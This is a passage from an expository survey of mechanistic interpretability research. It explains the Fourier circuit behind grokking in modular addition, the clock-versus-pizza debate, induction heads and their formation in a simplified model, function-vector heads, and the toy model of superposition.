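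Ablations supported the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that the output weights use, the network did worse than uniform guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

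The account is slightly incomplete because it omits a connection that bypasses the MLP and gives no formula for the remaining 79 neurons. Removing the connection left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to as much as 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. A proof of accuracy like those of Gross and colleagues would have to bound the contribution of those 79 neurons.

### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final method, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers.

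For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss, which means the network was memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, which means the Fourier circuit was forming. Test loss dropped and test accuracy jumped only after most of this learning, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

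Weight decay explains why the network switches from memorising to the Fourier circuit. Both solutions fit the training data, but the Fourier circuit does so with smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, and with enough training data the delay before generalising disappeared. Barez and colleagues describe later work by Varma and colleagues (2023) that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. Experiments confirmed two new effects that this account predicted. In ungrokking, a network falls back to poor test accuracy, and in semi-grokking, the late improvement is only partial.

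Restricted and excluded loss can't forecast grokking, because calculating them requires the key frequencies, which researchers learn from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) avoids part of this problem with a measure called the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the variation in the hidden neurons that depends only on a + b. A neuron that responds to a alone scores 0, and one that responds identically to every pair with the same sum scores 1. Researchers can calculate it without knowing the final frequencies, but they still have to know that the task is addition.

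Grokking also occurs in networks without this circuit and in models other than neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. The Fourier circuit explains what one network learned when it grokked, but a general theory of grokking must also cover these cases.

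### Clock and pizza

The method above needs multiplication, which attention can provide. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, prevented this by fixing the attention weights so that the network added the two embeddings. With p = 59, the network still learned the task, but by a different method. They named the original method the clock and the new one the pizza.

A pizza network starts from the midpoint between a and b on the circle. Since cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2)cos(w(a + b)/2), and the sines work the same way, the midpoint lies at half the summed angle or directly opposite it. Doubling the angle gives the sum in both cases, because the two directions differ by half a turn and doubling makes this a full turn. ReLU neurons can do this without multiplying two inputs, because they can compute absolute values: |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The resulting logits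 are

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's logit. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and it shrinks as their midpoint approaches the centre of the circle. For 3 and 5 modulo 7 it is 0.62, and for 3 and 6 it is 0.22. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so a pizza with k = 1 can't distinguish them, even though their sums differ. Using several frequencies solves this problem, because two numbers that are opposite each other at one frequency need not be opposite at another.

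Zhong and colleagues tested the pizza formula by keeping one circle of the embedding at a time. It explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of the fixed-attention network, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. They also scored networks from 0 to 1 on how much the correct logit depended on the distance between a and b, with higher scores meaning less dependence. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and an ordinary transformer scored 0.85. When they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, networks switched sharply between the two methods, and some ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel.

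Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They studied the values entering the first layer of MLP neurons, before ReLU. In both kinds of network, each neuron received roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), a wave in a plus a wave in b with nearly equal offsets φ. They proved that equal offsets make the neurons of one frequency form a flat disc, as in the pizza, not the circle that the clock requires. In both trained networks they took from Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. Across hundreds of new networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

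Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure at different places in the network. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to the neurons' activations after ReLU, which can create such products from a sum of waves. But this doesn't explain the gap between 0.17 and 0.85. The two networks may well represent the numbers in the same way at the first MLP layer and still differ in how much their final logits depend on the distance between a and b. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description should keep.

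### Other groups and a common description

The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set whose elements can be combined and whose combinations can be undone. The ways of reordering a list form another group, in which the order of the operations matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn all groups by a generalised version of the clock. In this version, the network represents each element as a matrix instead of a rotation, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and compares the product with each possible answer.

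Stander and colleagues (2024) trained networks on reorderings under the same conditions and described a different mechanism, based on cosets. In addition modulo 6, the sets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets, and knowing which coset contains the answer narrows it to two numbers. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that this finding refuted the claim that networks learn every group by matrix multiplication.

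McCracken and colleagues tried to describe the clock, the pizza and the cosets in a single way, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under that theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its value modulo 91, since 7 × 13 = 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but a wave can group numbers roughly as a remainder does. At k = 14, when 0 scores highest, the next highest are 8 and 105, then 16 and 97, which are the numbers nearest to 0 when counting in eights. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such set, and only the right answer is near the middle of all of them.

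The description implies that, if the frequencies are random, the number needed for a reasonable gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The paper's bound implies that four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give a gap above 0.4 with probability at least one half. For a modulus of about a million, twelve are enough for a gap above 1.2. In its experiments, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus in clocks, pizzas and MLPs. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred frequencies that gave exact cosets.

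This abstract description fits many networks partly because it leaves out how each one does the calculation. McCracken and colleagues tested it only on modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for reorderings, so its extension to other groups is a conjecture. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs.

### Why training finds waves

A network could represent the numbers in many other ways, so several groups have tried to prove that training favours waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied the margin, the gap between the right logit and the best wrong one on the network's worst example, with the total size of the weights held fixed. With very weak regularisation, the best possible network has the largest margin. They asked what that network looks like if it has one hidden layer and uses squaring instead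 of ReLU.

Each hidden neuron computes (u_a + v_b)² for inputs a and b and adds it to the logit for c with weight w_c, where u, v and w are lists of p weights. The square expands to u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a v_b. The first two terms each depend on only one input, so they give the right answer no advantage when averaged over all input pairs. After a Fourier transform, the advantage from the third term is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each frequency contributes the product of the strengths of u, v and w at that frequency.

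The limit on the weights applies to the squares of those strengths. A neuron that uses only one frequency, with strength s in each list, gets s³. Splitting the same budget evenly between two frequencies reduces each strength to s/√2, and the total to 2(s/√2)³, or about 0.71s³. The best neurons are therefore pure waves. Morwani and colleagues combined 4(p − 1) of them, 448 for p = 113, into a network where every pair has the same margin and all wrong answers tie. The average margin then equals the smallest, so no other network can do better. They also proved that every optimal network of at least this width consists of single-frequency neurons and uses every frequency.

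Real networks match the first conclusion better than the second. In ReLU networks trained with ordinary regularisation, a typical neuron had about 90% of its strength in one frequency. The theorem implies that a network uses 56 frequencies when p = 113, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learn nearly all the frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or more layers reduces the number to a handful, for reasons they don't know.

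The margin argument describes the best final network but not how training gets there. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, analysed training from very small weights, again with squaring neurons. At first, each neuron has almost no effect on the output and turns independently towards whatever would most reduce the remaining error. One group then grows quickly, the loss drops, and the process repeats on the error that is left. For modular addition, the theory predicts that the network learns one frequency at a time, starting with the strongest in the encoding of the numbers. In a test with p = 20 and an encoding made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned them in that order.

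Most experiments use an encoding in which all frequencies are equally strong, so this rule can't be used to predict which ones will dominate. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a lottery in which frequencies compete within each neuron and the winner depends on their random starting strengths and alignment. But Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, showed that a network with only one hidden neuron need not settle on a single frequency. This doesn't contradict Morwani and colleagues, whose theorem requires a wide network, but it means that training on the task doesn't always produce pure waves.

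*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to sequences of k elements from any finite group. Two-layer networks learn the group's basic matrix representations one at a time, with a bias toward small matrices that strengthens as k increases. The number of neurons required grows exponentially with k. Addition modulo 113 requires 336 neurons for two numbers and about 315,000 for ten. Recurrent and deeper networks can avoid this growth by adding two numbers at a time. Marchetti and colleagues proved only that such solutions exist, but they have partial evidence that training finds them in recurrent networks.

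### Addition in language models

Similar circuits also appear in networks that do more than add two numbers. In a model trained on a compositional arithmetic task, *Assign and Add* (2026) found an MLP neuron that matches the theoretical Fourier pattern for k = 11 almost perfectly. Large language models are a harder test because the addition they learn from text is ordinary, not modular, so 94 and 194 are different answers.

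Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that large language models also use a version of the clock. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have six to eight billion parameters, and found that each represents a number as a helix. The helix combines a straight line, which tracks the number's size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, 36 and 46 share a point, so the angle on that circle gives the last digit. They propose that the models combine the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and they tested this by intervening on the activations.

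Nikankin and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They identified the neurons that matter for arithmetic and sorted them by the inputs that activate them. One neuron might respond when an operand falls in a certain range, and another when the result has a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the logits of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the highest logit because it fits the most patterns. They call this a bag of heuristics.

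Two of the models appear in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The accounts may also overlap. A neuron that responds when the sum ends in 4 is a heuristic in one account and a peak of a wave with period 10 in the other. The accounts differ over whether the neurons work together as a single calculation. If the neurons do, moving the representation of *a* slightly along the helix should shift the answer by the same amount, even for pairs of numbers that are rare in the training text. There is less reason to expect this if the neurons are a loose collection of heuristics.

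Two papers clarify the question but do not settle it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) sets out competing explanations in advance, including the correct rule, and scores each on how well it predicts the model's answers and matches its behaviour under interventions. As the title indicates, heuristics scored best, but the task was comparing quantities. Scoring explanations of addition in the same way would test the two accounts directly. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Months and weekdays are such concepts, and they are where one would most expect a language model to add directly on a circle of 12 or 7.

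## Induction heads and a model of them with eight parameters

An induction head continues repeated patterns. After "A B … A", it makes "B" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small language models, and large models also contain many of them. Induction heads are therefore a better test than modular addition of whether a mechanism from a small network carries over to a large one.

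### Splitting a transformer into paths

Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer that has no layers. It encodes the current token x with a matrix W_E and converts the result into logits with a matrix W_U, so the logits are W_U W_E x. It can learn only which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A layer of attention heads adds one term per head. At position n, the logits become

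W_U W_E xₙ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(n, j) · W_U W_OV,ₕ W_E xⱼ

where Aₕ(n, j) is the share of its attention that head h pays to position j, and W_OV,ₕ determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. It is exact for a model without MLPs if one ignores layer normalisation. The attention shares come from a separate matrix, W_QK. If we record the shares and hold them fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

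Because of this separation, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of the mistaken phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The words "in" and "at" affect only how much the head attends to "keep", and attending to "keep" raises the probability of the same next words in both cases. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights of one-layer models.

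In a model with two layers, a head in the later layer can also read what an earlier head wrote. It can use this information in its queries, its keys or its values. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, heads mostly combined through the keys, and this is how they built induction heads. For "A B … A", the steps are:

1. At B, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and records that it was A.
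2. At the second A, a head in the second layer looks for positions with the record "the previous token was A". It finds B.
3. The second head copies B, which raises the logit for B.

One layer is not enough for this, because the key at B would contain only B itself. Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended where the account predicts. The matrices that should match a token with itself, or make a token raise its own logit, also had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected for matching and copying.

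### The early evidence from language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads appeared suddenly during training, at the same time as this score improved. In small attention-only models, removing the heads lowered the score.

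Removing most of the other heads raised the score. The score measures how much a model gains from context, and a damaged model can gain more because it is worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that only context can help it predict.

The models in these ablations also had no MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) shows why the omission matters. It ablated the strongest induction head in each of eight small open models and measured a copying score. In Pythia-70M, removing the head lowered the score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The head contributes to copying, but this result is not evidence that attention matters more than the MLP.

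### Networks trained on Markov chains

For ordinary text, nobody knows the best possible prediction, so it is hard to tell which algorithm a network uses. Gibson, Cui and Reddy avoided this problem in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* by training networks on Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each of their chains had ten states, so a table of 100 probabilities describes it. They drew K such tables at random and generated sequences from them. They then trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head and one MLP in each layer, to predict the next state in these sequences.

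A network can do this by estimating probabilities from the current sequence, or by identifying which of the K chains produced the sequence and using that chain's memorised table. Either way, it can use single states or pairs of neighbouring states as evidence. This gives four algorithms, and Gibson and colleagues calculated the ideal predictions for each. The network's predictions were almost always close to those of one of the four.

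| Regime | What the network measures | How it predicts | Main parts of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G1** | How often each state occurs | Uses these frequencies | The first head averages and the first MLP converts to logits |
| **G2** | What followed the current state before | Uses these counts | An induction head |
| **M1** | How often each state occurs | Recalls the chain that fits | The first head averages and both MLPs recall the table |
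| **M2** | Which pairs of neighbours occur | Recalls the chain that fits | The first MLP encodes pairs, the second head averages them and the second MLP recalls the table |

In G2, suppose the current state has occurred 20 times before and was followed by state 7 five times. The ideal prediction for state 7 is (5 + 1)/(20 + 10), or 20%. The added 1 and 10 keep the estimate from being extreme when there is little evidence. This method works on any chain but needs a long sequence to be precise. With 128 training chains, ideal recall from pairs is near its best after about 100 states, while the ideal G2 predictor needs roughly 10,000 to do comparably well. However, recall fails on chains outside the training set.

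Every network started in G1. With few chains, it then moved to M1 and gradually to M2. With many chains, it stayed in G1 for a while and then jumped to G2. With an intermediate number, some networks jumped to G2 but later drifted into M2, losing their ability to handle new chains. Park and colleagues (2024) had already described these regimes, and Gibson and colleagues set out to explain the circuits and the boundaries between the regimes.

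### Tracing the four circuits

Gibson and colleagues traced a sparse circuit for each regime by ablating the network's 23 connections one at a time. The sparse M2 circuit comes from a network trained on K = 32 chains. For K = 64 and 128, they had to include many more edges in the M2 circuit to recover the network's performance.

In the M2 circuit, which was new, the second attention head spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages the encoded pairs into one vector, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. The encoding has to be non-linear because averaging a linear encoding would average each member of a pair separately, which would show how often each state occurs but not which states occur together.

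To test whether this vector identifies the chain, Gibson and colleagues took the second attention head's output on a sequence from chain A and patched it into a run on a sequence from chain B. The network then predicted the next state using A's table. Further tests suggested that the vector represents which stored chain is likely, not the pair frequencies themselves.

### The reduction to eight parameters

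Even this small transformer is too complicated to solve on paper, so Gibson and colleagues built a simpler model of G2 alone. They assumed an unlimited supply of chains, which makes recall useless. They represented each state by its own coordinate, kept the outputs of the two layers in separate coordinates, and dropped the first MLP. A weighted average of four simple predictions replaced the second:

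prediction = w_A·x_N + w_B·Σᵢ A₁(N, i)xᵢ + w_C·Σᵢ A₂(N, i)xᵢ + w_D·Σᵢ Σⱼ A₂(N, i)A₁(i, j)xⱼ

Here x_N is the last state, and A₁ and A₂ are the attention shares in the two layers. The w_A term predicts that the last state will repeat. The w_B and w_C terms predict the states that the first and second heads attend to. The w_D term predicts the states reached by following attention back through both layers. The four weights add up to 1, so only three are free.

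Symmetry removes most of the other parameters. A matrix that compares ten states with one another has 100 entries, but the random chains treat all states alike. The ten entries that compare a state with itself should therefore grow together, and so should the 90 that compare different states. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so one number, the gap between the two values, can replace the whole matrix. The first layer needs one such number. The second needs four, because the current position and each earlier position both hold a state and a summary from the first layer, which gives four pairs to compare. These five numbers and the three free weights make eight parameters.

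The model also has a learned bias for each distance between positions. One of these biases, δ, turns out to be as important as any of the eight. It controls how strongly the first head prefers the immediately preceding state. The other important number, β, controls how strongly the second head prefers positions where the first layer's summary matches the current state. In training, the remaining attention parameters stayed near zero, so the two heads reduce to:

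- A₁(i, j) ∝ e^δ if j = i − 1, and 1 for other positions
- A₂(N, i) ∝ e^(βmᵢ), where mᵢ is the share of position i's first-layer attention that falls on copies of the current state

When δ is large, mᵢ is 1 if the state before position i matches the current state and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sequence is C A B A C A B A. The states that followed A are B, C and B, so an ideal induction head gives B a probability of two thirds and C one third. With w_C = 1 and a very large δ, the prediction changes with β as follows:

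| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **1** | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| **5** | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The head only counts how often each state occurs when β = 0, as in G1, and is an almost perfect induction head when β = 5.

Gibson and colleagues let the entries of each matrix vary freely during training instead of imposing the symmetry. The entries that compare a state with itself grew equally, as the argument requires.

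### How the circuit starts to form

At the start of training, w_A quickly falls to zero because repeating the last state is usually a bad prediction. The other three weights are then one third each, and β and δ are zero. Both heads spread their attention evenly, so the model is in G1.

An induction head requires both β and δ, and a simple calculation finds that the loss depends on their product. At zero there is then nothing to push either of them. Making both negative would also reduce the loss at first, although it would take the model away from an induction head. A more careful calculation finds two small effects that push both upwards. With training time t and sequence length N, the approximate growth rates are:

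- dβ/dt ≈ I·H_N/(3N)
- dδ/dt ≈ F₁/(3N)

H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows like log N. I is a positive number that depends on how much the current state reveals about the next.

The push on δ exists because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. With ten states, the probability averages 10.8% instead of 10%, because some states are likely to repeat and can do so twice in a row. Attending to the state before the current one therefore helps a little, even without an induction head. F₁ is about 0.08, so for sequences of 1,024 states the rate is only about 0.00003.

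The push on β comes from the first head's averages. If state S often follows the current state, then the current state often comes just before earlier copies of S, so the first head's average at those positions contains slightly too much of the current state. Attending more to those positions leads the second head to S, a good prediction. The effect at position i is proportional to 1/i, and summing it over the sequence gives H_N.

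Neither effect needs an induction head, and the one that first moves δ acts through w_B, a term that disappears from the final solution. Once β and δ are near 1, softmax makes the benefit rise steeply, and the loss drops quickly. The sudden jump to G2 therefore follows a long period of steady drift.

### Testing the growth laws

Gibson and colleagues tested this theory by replacing the second-to-last state in each sequence with a random one. This removed the short-range correlation that pushes δ but left the longer-range statistics intact. Without that push, δ should grow only through its link with β. Since β is proportional to t, the growth rate of δ should be too, which would make δ proportional to t². In the simplified model, β grew as t with and without the change, while δ went from growing as t to growing as t². This is stronger evidence than a slowdown alone would have been, because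 the theory predicted the shape of the curve.

The theory also predicts that the time before the jump to G2 grows as N/log N, because β grows faster than δ and determines the timing. Going from 256 to 1,024 states should therefore multiply the time by about 3.2 rather than 4. The simplified model followed this rule, as did a two-layer transformer without the first MLP when its training loss covered only the last prediction in each sequence. If the loss covers every position, as in ordinary language-model training, the expected time is proportional to N/(log N)². Results with stochastic gradient descent were consistent with that.

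The law fails under more realistic conditions. AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers, rescales updates by their recent size, which can cancel the effect of sequence length. When the loss covered every position, the time to the jump was roughly constant. The predicted scaling also failed with rotary positional encoding, which marks positions by rotating queries and keys. Starting from very small attention weights changed how β and δ grew.

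These exceptions matter because Gibson and colleagues' original transformer used both AdamW and rotary encoding. The eight-parameter model explains how an induction head can form and why it forms suddenly, but it doesn't predict how long the original network takes. It also assumes an unlimited number of chains, so it can't explain when a network will memorise instead.

### The thresholds near 94 and 7,000

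Whether a network first memorises or generalises depends on which circuit forms sooner. The time needed to form an induction head hardly depends on K, but memorising takes longer as K grows. Suppose the prediction is θ times one circuit's output plus 1 − θ times the other's. Training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better, and a circuit with a small weight receives little training signal. The circuit that predicts better early in training can therefore keep the larger weight, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

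The two circuits were evenly matched at about K = 94. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on that many chains, differing only in their random starting weights. Some formed an induction head early, and others still had none after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues then found that reducing the learning rate for attention to the previous state by 90% roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain, which made memorising easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. Changing the learning rate didn't alter the architecture, so the threshold can't depend only on what the network can represent.

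Just above K = 94, networks that had learned to generalise eventually memorised the chains, because memorising gives a lower training loss. The time this took increased sharply with K, roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², which suggests that a network with about 7,000 chains or more would never memorise them. A separate estimate, based on the falling share of chains that networks memorised, put the limit at around 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations from networks that reached M2, since no finite run can show that a network will never memorise.

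Gibson and colleagues attribute this upper limit to capacity. They tested this with a minimal model of the M2 circuit, in which one MLP encodes neighbouring pairs and a second reads the average of the encodings. The model's limit rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector while that length was below 100, the number of entries in a chain's table. Removing a hidden layer from the second MLP cut the limit tenfold, while adding one to the first made almost no difference. The limit thus seems to come from turning the vector into predictions rather than from identifying the chain.

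The same minimal model could also generalise to new chains when it had a long enough task vector and was trained on enough different chains. It can't form an induction head, so it must get the pair frequencies from the average. Gibson and colleagues found something similar in the full transformer when they forced the second head to attend evenly. Good predictions on new chains therefore don't prove that a network has an induction head, and identifying the circuit requires looking inside the network.

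### A Bayesian account of the copying head

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied the first step of an induction head, copying the previous token, as a separate task. They used a single attention layer that has to output the token before each position. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a random prior on the weights, rather than following training step by step.

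Symmetry again simplifies the problem. Lavie and colleagues wrote the L × L table of attention from every position to every other as a mixture of two patterns:

G = c₁·(1/L) + c_G·(G*/√L)

The first pattern attends equally to all L positions, and the second, G*, attends only to the previous position. The coefficients c₁ and c_G are order parameters, summary quantities that show which pattern dominates.

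With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumped from nearly uniform to copying at about 300 training sequences, where the two patterns were equally probable and the loss dropped sharply. With linear attention, which has no softmax, the layer first learned to attend evenly to everything and then shifted gradually towards copying. Lavie and colleagues confirmed the difference by sampling from the probability distribution and by ordinary training with the Adam optimiser.

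Gibson and colleagues also trace the sudden change to softmax, but they describe what happens during training, as β and δ grow slowly until the loss drops sharply. In Lavie and colleagues' model, more data changes which solution is best, and whether training reaches that solution is a separate question. The Bayesian theory also assumes very wide layers, large noise and a task that supplies the correct copy at every position. In a language model, an induction head has to emerge from next-token prediction, where copying the previous token is useful only once a later head can use the copy. The theory implies that transformers with linear attention should learn the copying step less abruptly, which researchers could check in larger models.

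### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

Suppose a prompt reads "hot: cold, big: small, tall:". The model can't copy the right continuation, "short", because it appears nowhere in the prompt. Instead, the model has to infer from the examples that the task is antonyms and retrieve the answer from its weights. Hendel et al. (2023) and Todd et al. (2024) showed that certain attention heads carry a vector that represents the task. Adding the vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt. Researchers call such vectors function vectors, and the heads that carry them function-vector heads.

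In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored induction heads by their attention to the right token in repeated random sequences. To score function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the two top groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads had high induction scores, usually around the 90th to 95th percentile.

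This correlation can distort the results of ablation studies, because removing induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of up to 20% of heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either type had similar effects.

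The result depended on the measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had scored it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that score, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads therefore help a model use repetition in long texts but contribute little to learning a new task from examples. The early evidence was sound for the score it used but didn't support the broader claim.

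The task vector that Gibson and colleagues found may be a small-scale counterpart of a function vector, since both summarise the context and determine which stored knowledge a later part of the network uses. However, Gibson and colleagues note that nobody has yet found the circuit that produces such representations in a large language model.

Function-vector heads don't all help, either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) selected candidate heads in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to label pairs of numbers by a hidden rule, such as A if the sum exceeds 7 and B otherwise. Some heads, called writers, supported the right label, and others, called cancellers, opposed it. On 500 new prompts per setting, removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while removing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4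 points.

In one setting with the smallest model, removing the writers lowered the score for the right label by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. An experimenter who ablated only the whole group would have concluded that it did nothing. However, accuracy in that setting was only 54.6% before any ablation, when guessing gives about 50%. The cancellers may behave differently in models that can do the task well. Even in the models tested, heads that opposed the right answer on the number rules supported it on antonyms.

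Training also affects how much a model relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary language model of 3 billion parameters with two others that reuse layers. One starts shallow and repeatedly duplicates its middle layers during training, and the other runs the same block of layers twice. Ablating induction heads hurt both more than the ordinary model, at learning from examples and at predicting later tokens. Function-vector heads remained important in all three models. Yin and Steinhardt's finding may therefore not apply to every transformer of a similar size.

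Induction heads could still matter as a stage in a network's development. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Accuracy on few-example tasks also began to rise when induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that the simpler induction mechanism might help a network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

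*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reduced the incentive to copy by leaving out the training loss on tokens that an induction head could have predicted. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads and did not go through the usual sudden change, but they still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Strong induction heads are therefore not necessary for this ability, though the weaker ones that remained may have helped.

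## The toy model of superposition and the dispute over it

The research on induction heads treated whole attention heads as units. Explaining an MLP layer requires smaller units, but single neurons often look unsuitable because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In one small language model, a neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Ablating that neuron to study how the model handles one of these also disturbs how it handles the other three.

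Superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, would explain why some neurons respond to more than one feature (polysemanticity). But the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible cause. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents one feature in the direction (1, 1) and another in the direction (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles and the layer has as many dimensions as features, so there is no superposition.

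Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check findings against. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial features they had chosen.

### Two features in one dimension

The network receives n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is usually absent, with a value of 0, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

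- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by its importance. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The dot product of two columns measures interference, which is how much one feature affects the other's output.

A model with two equally important features, one hidden dimension, W = (1, −1) and no bias computes the hidden value h = x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). It reconstructs inputs of 0.8 and 0 exactly. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.3, it outputs 0.5 and 0, so each output is wrong by 0.3.

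When both features are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two inputs. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. If each feature is active with probability p, both are active with probability p², and superposition gives an average total squared error of p²/3. Storing the first feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the second gives p/3 instead. At p = 0.05, the error is about 0.0008 with superposition and about 0.0167 with the second feature dropped, which is 20 times as much.

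This advantage depends on ReLU. Without it, an input of 0.8 and 0 would come back as 0.8 and −0.8, and the expected loss would be 2p/3, twice the loss from dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

A bias improves the alternative, because the network can then output the dropped feature's average, p/2, instead of 0. The loss falls to p/3 − p²/4, which makes little difference at p = 0.05, so superposition is still better when features are rare. If both features are always active, however, the alternative's loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for W = (1, −1).

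### The phase diagram and the polygons

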